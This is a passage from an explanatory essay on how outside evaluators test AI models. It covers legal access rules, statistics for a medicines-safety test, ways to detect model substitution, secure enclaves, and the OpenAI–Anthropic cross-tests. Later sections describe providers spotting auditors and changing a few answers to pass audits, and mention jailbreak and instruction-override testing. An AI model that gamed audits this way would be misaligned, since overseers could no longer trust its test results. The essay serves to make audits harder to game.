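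The code also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help with the complaint that a weak harness or a refusal hid what the model could do. Signatories also offer a limited safe harbour by agreeing not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting the company's timetable for disclosing flaws. The developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so access remains selective.

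OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets both the EU code and California's law, states only that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, which "may include" independent evaluators. On its own, this wording does not commit the company to either. It may be loose wording in a document that covers two legal systems, and OpenAI does use outside evaluators. But the EU code is the better source to quote for the company's obligations in Europe.

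The framework also shows that these rules apply to few safety disputes. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that fails to alert a parent, or gives one patient bad medical advice, would be unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk.

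For the dangers it does cover, the framework makes some access objections harder to raise. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. An evaluator with limited access could therefore show that a model may have crossed a threshold, and ask OpenAI to apply the same caution to her result.

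OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its judgement that a risk is acceptable. If it published these, an outsider who found that one had been met could cite the company's own standard. For its most capable models, the company decides every six months whether to update its risk report. One reason it gives for not updating it is that it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model it is about to replace, but leaves people who keep using that model with an older report.

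### American disclosure laws and the White House accord

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and describes how far third parties took part. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and send it summaries of risks from models they use internally.

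SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access. A developer could report that no outsider took part and still comply. But outsiders can test the claims a developer discloses. If a developer promises a safeguard in its framework and an evaluator finds it missing, the developer can't easily deny having made the promise, and the state can seek penalties for breaking the framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

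The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It would not obviously protect someone who takes confidential information to an outside safety group, as the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI had allegedly done. An embedded evaluator therefore cannot assume that the law protects staff who speak to her.

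The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report serious incidents. It too relies on developers to publish their safety practices and does not give independent researchers a right to test models. In a dispute about access, both laws help an evaluator hold a developer to its own description of a test but don't help her repeat it.

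OpenAI's November pilots, which it presented as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord, went further than either state law in one respect, because they brought outsiders into the company. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and set the scope of their work, and the evaluators had no regulator to appeal to. The US government also tests new models before release, but those tests give access to officials and not to independent researchers.

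### Court orders for chat logs

Someone who sues a developer can ask the court to make it hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. The copyright cases against OpenAI show how discovery can test an access objection. The *New York Times* and other publishers produced examples of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI replied that these outputs were atypical and that the publishers had got them by using the product in ways ordinary users don't. The court later ordered the company to hand over a large sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

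The publishers had claimed that copying happened, and OpenAI responded with a claim about how often it happened, much as Meta did when the *Wall Street Journal* tested its chatbots. But the frequency of copying does matter for estimating how much business the publishers lost, and only OpenAI had the records to measure that frequency.

A large random sample could answer that question quite precisely. If experts found long copied passages in ten of 10 million conversations, the true rate would probably be between 5 and 18 in every 10 million. If they found none, the rate would almost certainly be below 3 in 10 million. At a billion conversations a month, that rate would still allow up to 300 cases a month, so finding none in the sample would not prove that copying never happens.

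The conversations would also show what users had typed before they got a copied passage. If they had asked an ordinary question about the news, OpenAI's objection would fail for those cases. If they had pasted in the first half of an article and asked for the rest, OpenAI would have been largely right about how the copying happens.

Experts on both sides would first need to agree on a sample that covers the products and months in dispute. If OpenAI added a filter after the lawsuit began, later conversations would contain fewer copied passages. The experts should also exclude any of the publishers' own tests when they count ordinary use. They would need to agree on how to handle anonymisation too, because news articles are full of names. Software that deletes names from the logs could break up a copied passage, and a search for exact matches would then miss it.

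The sample can't settle whether OpenAI was allowed to train its models on the articles, because the facts relevant to that legal question are in the training data, not the conversations.

OpenAI's privacy objection deserves more weight than its claim about typical use. People tell ChatGPT about their health, their families and their legal problems, and none of the users in the sample chose to take part in the case. Removing names and email addresses may not be enough to protect their identities. A conversation that mentions a small town, a rare illness and a recent divorce could identify someone to a neighbour. Confidentiality orders limit who can read the logs, but every extra copy increases the risk of a leak or theft.

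It would be less intrusive for OpenAI to run the publishers' matching software on its own computers and hand over only the conversations the software flagged, along with the total number searched. The publishers would also need to read a small random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how much copying the software had missed. This would expose perhaps a few thousand conversations instead of millions. Because OpenAI would control the search, a neutral expert should supervise it and confirm that the software had searched the full set of conversations.

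Virginia and Oregon could use discovery in the same way in their lawsuits over Grok. They could ask how many sexualised images Grok generated, including those in private chats, which outside researchers could not count. They would not need to see users' names or most of the images to get this number.

Only the parties to a lawsuit can use discovery, however, and a judge will limit it to what the case requires. A settlement may also end the case before anyone publishes the results. As part of a settlement, the parties could agree to release the counts, sampling method and error rates of the search, which would not reveal what any user wrote.

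## Running and reporting a test so that objections can be checked

Courts and regulators can take years to produce the records that would settle a dispute. An evaluator can deal with many objections much sooner if she plans for them before she starts. Imagine a company that says its chatbot calls a dangerous combination of medicines safe less than 1% of the time. To test this claim, she could go through seven steps:

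1. Write down the claim, the scoring rule and the pass mark.
2. Send the company the design and ask for its objections before any result exists.
3. Fix the version and settings.
4. Vary any that the company disputes, and nothing else.
5. Log every trial.
6. Let the company rerun the test.
7. Publish the company's reply together with her answer to it.

She draws 400 questions at random from a list of 2,000 that pharmacists wrote. She judges the result by the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate of harmful answers in about 95% of repeated tests. The chatbot fails if the whole interval is above 1% and passes if the whole interval is below it. With 400 trials, eight or more harmful answers mean a fail, none means a pass, and one to seven leave the claim undecided. She publishes this rule before the test, so she can't tighten it after seeing the result,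 and the company can't decide afterwards that 3% was acceptable.

The company needs to see the test's design, but not its questions, before the tester runs it. The tester asks which version and interface the company considers right, and what result would make it withdraw its claim. Some companies have already partly answered these questions, as OpenAI did in its guidance on harnesses. If the company raises a good objection at this stage, the problem is easy to fix.

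To keep the version the same throughout the test, she should choose a dated release where the company offers one. In an app she usually can't choose, so she should record the date, the app's version and the account settings. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family or developer but got details such as their size right less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make many of them claim to be another company's model.

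The tester's logs should include refusals, timeouts and any trial she threw out, with the reason. Two pharmacists score the answers without knowing which version produced them.

### Twelve harmful answers in 400

Suppose the company ignores her invitation to comment. She runs the test through its API and gets 12 harmful answers, or 3%. The 95% interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the chatbot fails.

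That interval comes from Wilson's method, which includes every true rate at which a count of 12 would be unsurprising. For a true rate p, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/400. The interval contains each p within 1.96 standard errors of 3%. At 1.7%, for example, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, so 3% is about two standard errors away and 1.7% is near the lower end of the interval.

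The calculation accounts only for chance and assumes 400 separate questions. If she had asked 40 questions ten times each, she would have learned less, because answers to the same question tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between repeats, the 400 answers would give about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.1% to 8.2%.

A test with no failures can still miss a low failure rate. If a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of trials gives about the same limit, and by that rule the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

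### Rerunning the test four ways

The company now replies that she tested an old version and that the public uses its app, not the API. If she tested only the current version in the app and the failures disappeared, nobody would know whether the new version or the app had made the difference. She should test both versions through both the app and the API, on the same days and with the same 400 new questions from the list. She can also put the original 400 questions to the current version, to see whether the company has fixed the fault or only its answers to those questions.

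The table shows some possible results, as harmful answers out of 400.

| Old version, API | Old version, app | Current version, API | Current version, app | What it means for the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | It fails, because neither version nor interface matters |
| 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | The company is right about the version and wrong about the interface |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 2 | It is right about the interface, but businesses that use the API still have the problem |
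| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | It is right on both counts, since either change is enough |
| 12 | 11 | 13 | 1 | It is right about today's app, but only because the two changes work together |
| 12 | 13 | 12 | 30 | The conditions did matter, but the first test made the app look too safe |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | The original result has not repeated, so both sides should look for an unrecorded difference |

Real results will be less clear-cut. If two versions were equally safe, a split as uneven as 12 against 4 would still occur about one time in 13. If the interface makes no difference, she can combine the app and API results for each version. A split as uneven as 24 against 8, with 800 trials of each version, would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Readers can also use these counts in Bayes' rule instead of guessing about false alarms.

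The company may have withdrawn the old version. If the current app still gives harmful answers 3% of the time, the withdrawal hardly matters, because the finding applies to today's customers. If the failures are gone, she can't tell whether the company fixed a real fault or her first test was wrong.

The company should then repeat at least the current-app test itself and publish every transcript. If it finds no harmful answers where she found 12, the two sides can compare logs to see why. The company's staff may have used accounts with an extra filter, or scored the same answers more leniently.

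### Showing which model answered

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows which version of the model answered her, but often she has only the company's label. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical check for this. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, she can pool the answers, randomly split them into two sets many times, and recalculate the gap for each split.

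Gao and colleagues set the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it caught a typical (median) alteration, such as compressing the model to save money, 77.4% of the time. Each check of a commercial service cost less than $1. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Some of those differences may have come from software errors rather than deliberate substitutions.

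Outsiders rarely have a trusted copy of a closed model to compare against. They can instead compare the API's answers with its earlier ones, which shows whether the model changed between two dates but not which model was running on either date. Providers can also hide a substitution by using the substitute for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of a model's answers with those of a compressed version, the test detected the substitution no better than chance.

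Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for services that answer some requests with a model other than the one they claim to use. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. Each check used 200 requests, cost under $0.16 in API charges, and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

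The tester needs the claimed model's weights to run this test. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. A complete switch should be easier to detect than a partial one, but "you tested the old version" may still be among the hardest objections to check from outputs alone.

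Some interfaces also reveal the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Each request needs only one token of output, so an evaluator could check every hour during her test that the model hadn't changed. This works only if the company provides the probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API provided them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's provided none.

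An evaluator who buys access through a reseller may not get the advertised model, a risk that buying directly from the developer avoids. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines the reseller market. *KBF* (2026) tests for substitution by comparing a reseller with the official API on questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. In simulations where 15% of requests went to another model, it caught the substitution 95% of the time.

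### Signed records, secure hardware and proofs

A developer could settle most version disputes by digitally signing a record of each answer, with the time, model version, settings and hidden instructions. Signing takes very few resources, and the developer couldn't later change the record unnoticed, though it could still sign a false one. The record would be easier to check if it included the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in generating an answer. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, a shared seed makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so an auditor with access to the model could regenerate the answer and compare the two.

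Secure hardware can produce records that don't depend on the developer's honesty. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. It can also sign a statement of which software and files it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run a private test on a private model:

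1. The evaluator sends in her encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer sends in its encrypted model.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, together with a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes it.
3. The signed result goes into a public log.
4. When customers use the model in an enclave later, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

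Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for a GPU without an enclave. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Cai and colleagues found that using the enclave on one of these GPUs slowed the model by about 15% when it handled one request at a time and by under 3% when it handled 64.

Agreeing on what to run can take longer than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used an old public model and five rows of public data in place of secret ones. The process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computation.

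Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. Neither tester saw the model's weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that hiding the prompts stops a developer from training on them. A neutral expert could still read the transcripts if the developer disputed the scoring.

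Everyone involved in an enclave test has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken the security of earlier enclaves. Large models are harder to protect because they run on many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of signals between GPUs could leak secrets. Testing a model in an enclave also doesn't prove that customers get the same model, unless the product runs in an enclave too.

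Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics rather than trusted hardware, let a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to prove that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on public questions. The main obstacle is the amount of computing they need. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) found them far from efficient enough for the largest language models, and a year later Schnabl and colleagues still described one such method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Here too, the proof covers a particular set of weights, which may not be the set used in the product.

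### When the developer recognises the tester

A developer can also run the right model and still treat the tester differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts they found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than a wider search would have shown.

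Changing very few answers can spoil a test. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares a system's approval rates for two groups of people, with 200 queries for each group. A company could hide a one-percentage-point gap by changing two of the 400 answers. In the medicines test, changing five of the 12 harmful answers would turn a fail into an undecided result.

One proposal is to make the company answer many more queries and use encryption to hide which ones count. To be confident of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, and each false answer adds to the risk that the auditor catches it. She can do so by including some queries whose true answers she already knows, for instance from an ordinary account. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that she must keep these answers private, because a company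 that knows what she expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

The simplest precaution is to run part of the test from accounts the developer doesn't know about. If the declared account gets no harmful answers in 300 trials and ordinary accounts get nine in 300, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 0.4% if all the accounts were treated the same. The difference could still have an innocent cause, such as a filter the developer is introducing gradually, so the evaluator should ask about it before accusing anyone. She should also check the terms of service, which may forbid undeclared accounts.

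### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models and publish the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that filters would not interfere with the tests.

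The results were mixed for both. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while the two OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI also reported that its automatic grader had made errors in one jailbreak test, and that the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for those errors. This disclosure suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to embarrass a rival.

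OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own far better. In one test, OpenAI took attacks that people had found by working on its own models and replayed them word for word against Claude. Claude scored well, but the test did not measure whether it would resist attacks designed for it. Both companies also said that the tests did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic was looking for "the most concerning actions that these models might try to take", as quoted in ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*.

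OpenAI replied to Anthropic's findings in its own report. It accepted that its models had room for improvement in several areas, including how readily they helped with misuse, and said that GPT-5, released that August, did much better. Running Anthropic's tests on GPT-5 would be the most direct way to check that claim.

When two companies test each other, each has a reason to be fair, since the other is preparing a report on it, but each has the same reason to go easy. Mutual testing also depends on the companies' relationship. In the month the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

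### A one-page record of conditions

Most disputes in this field are about details that fit on one page. The record below covers much of what AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose, using invented entries for the medicines test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot calls a dangerous combination of medicines safe less than 1% of the time |
| Pass mark | Eight or more harmful answers in 400 is a fail, none is a pass; published March 2 |
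| Funding and ties | A charity paid; no tester has worked for the company or a rival |
| Objections invited | Design sent March 3; no reply by March 17 |
| Version and interface | Dated January release, through the API, March 18 to 20 |
| Evidence of version | The company's label; comparison prompts on the first and last days showed no change |
| Account and settings | New paid account, default settings, no added instructions |
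| Safeguards | Those that any API customer gets |
| Questions | 400 drawn at random from 2,000 by pharmacists; not a sample of real use |
| Effort | One attempt per question, with no rewording or follow-up |
| Scoring | Two pharmacists, unaware of the version; a third settled nine disagreements |
| Result | 12 of 400, or 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) |
| Discarded trials | Six timeouts, all repeated |
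| Access refused | The date of the last change to the filters |
| Material withheld | 1,200 questions not yet used, kept for later tests |
| Rerun and reply | Four-way rerun, the company's transcripts, its reply and the evaluator's answer, all attached |

### Telling a sound reply from an evasive one

A sound reply names a fact that someone can check, such as the release that was live on March 18. It also explains how that fact would change the result, and roughly by how much. The company supplies the least sensitive record that would prove its point, publishes its whole rerun, and accepts whatever part of the finding survives. These are signs of an evasive reply:

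- The company answers an existence claim with a rate.
- It criticises the evaluator for lacking information that it refused to give her.
- It says it has fixed the problem but won't allow a new test.
- It relies on an objection that would make the finding worse if it were true.
- It applies a standard that its own published tests don't meet.
- It drops each objection when the evidence goes against it and raises another.

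One of these signs alone may only mean that a press officer answered in a hurry. The company may also be protecting its users, but then it should be willing to show the records in confidence. Evaluators should meet the same standard. If the company asks for the 12 harmful answers and the evaluator won't show them even in confidence, readers have good reason to doubt her result.
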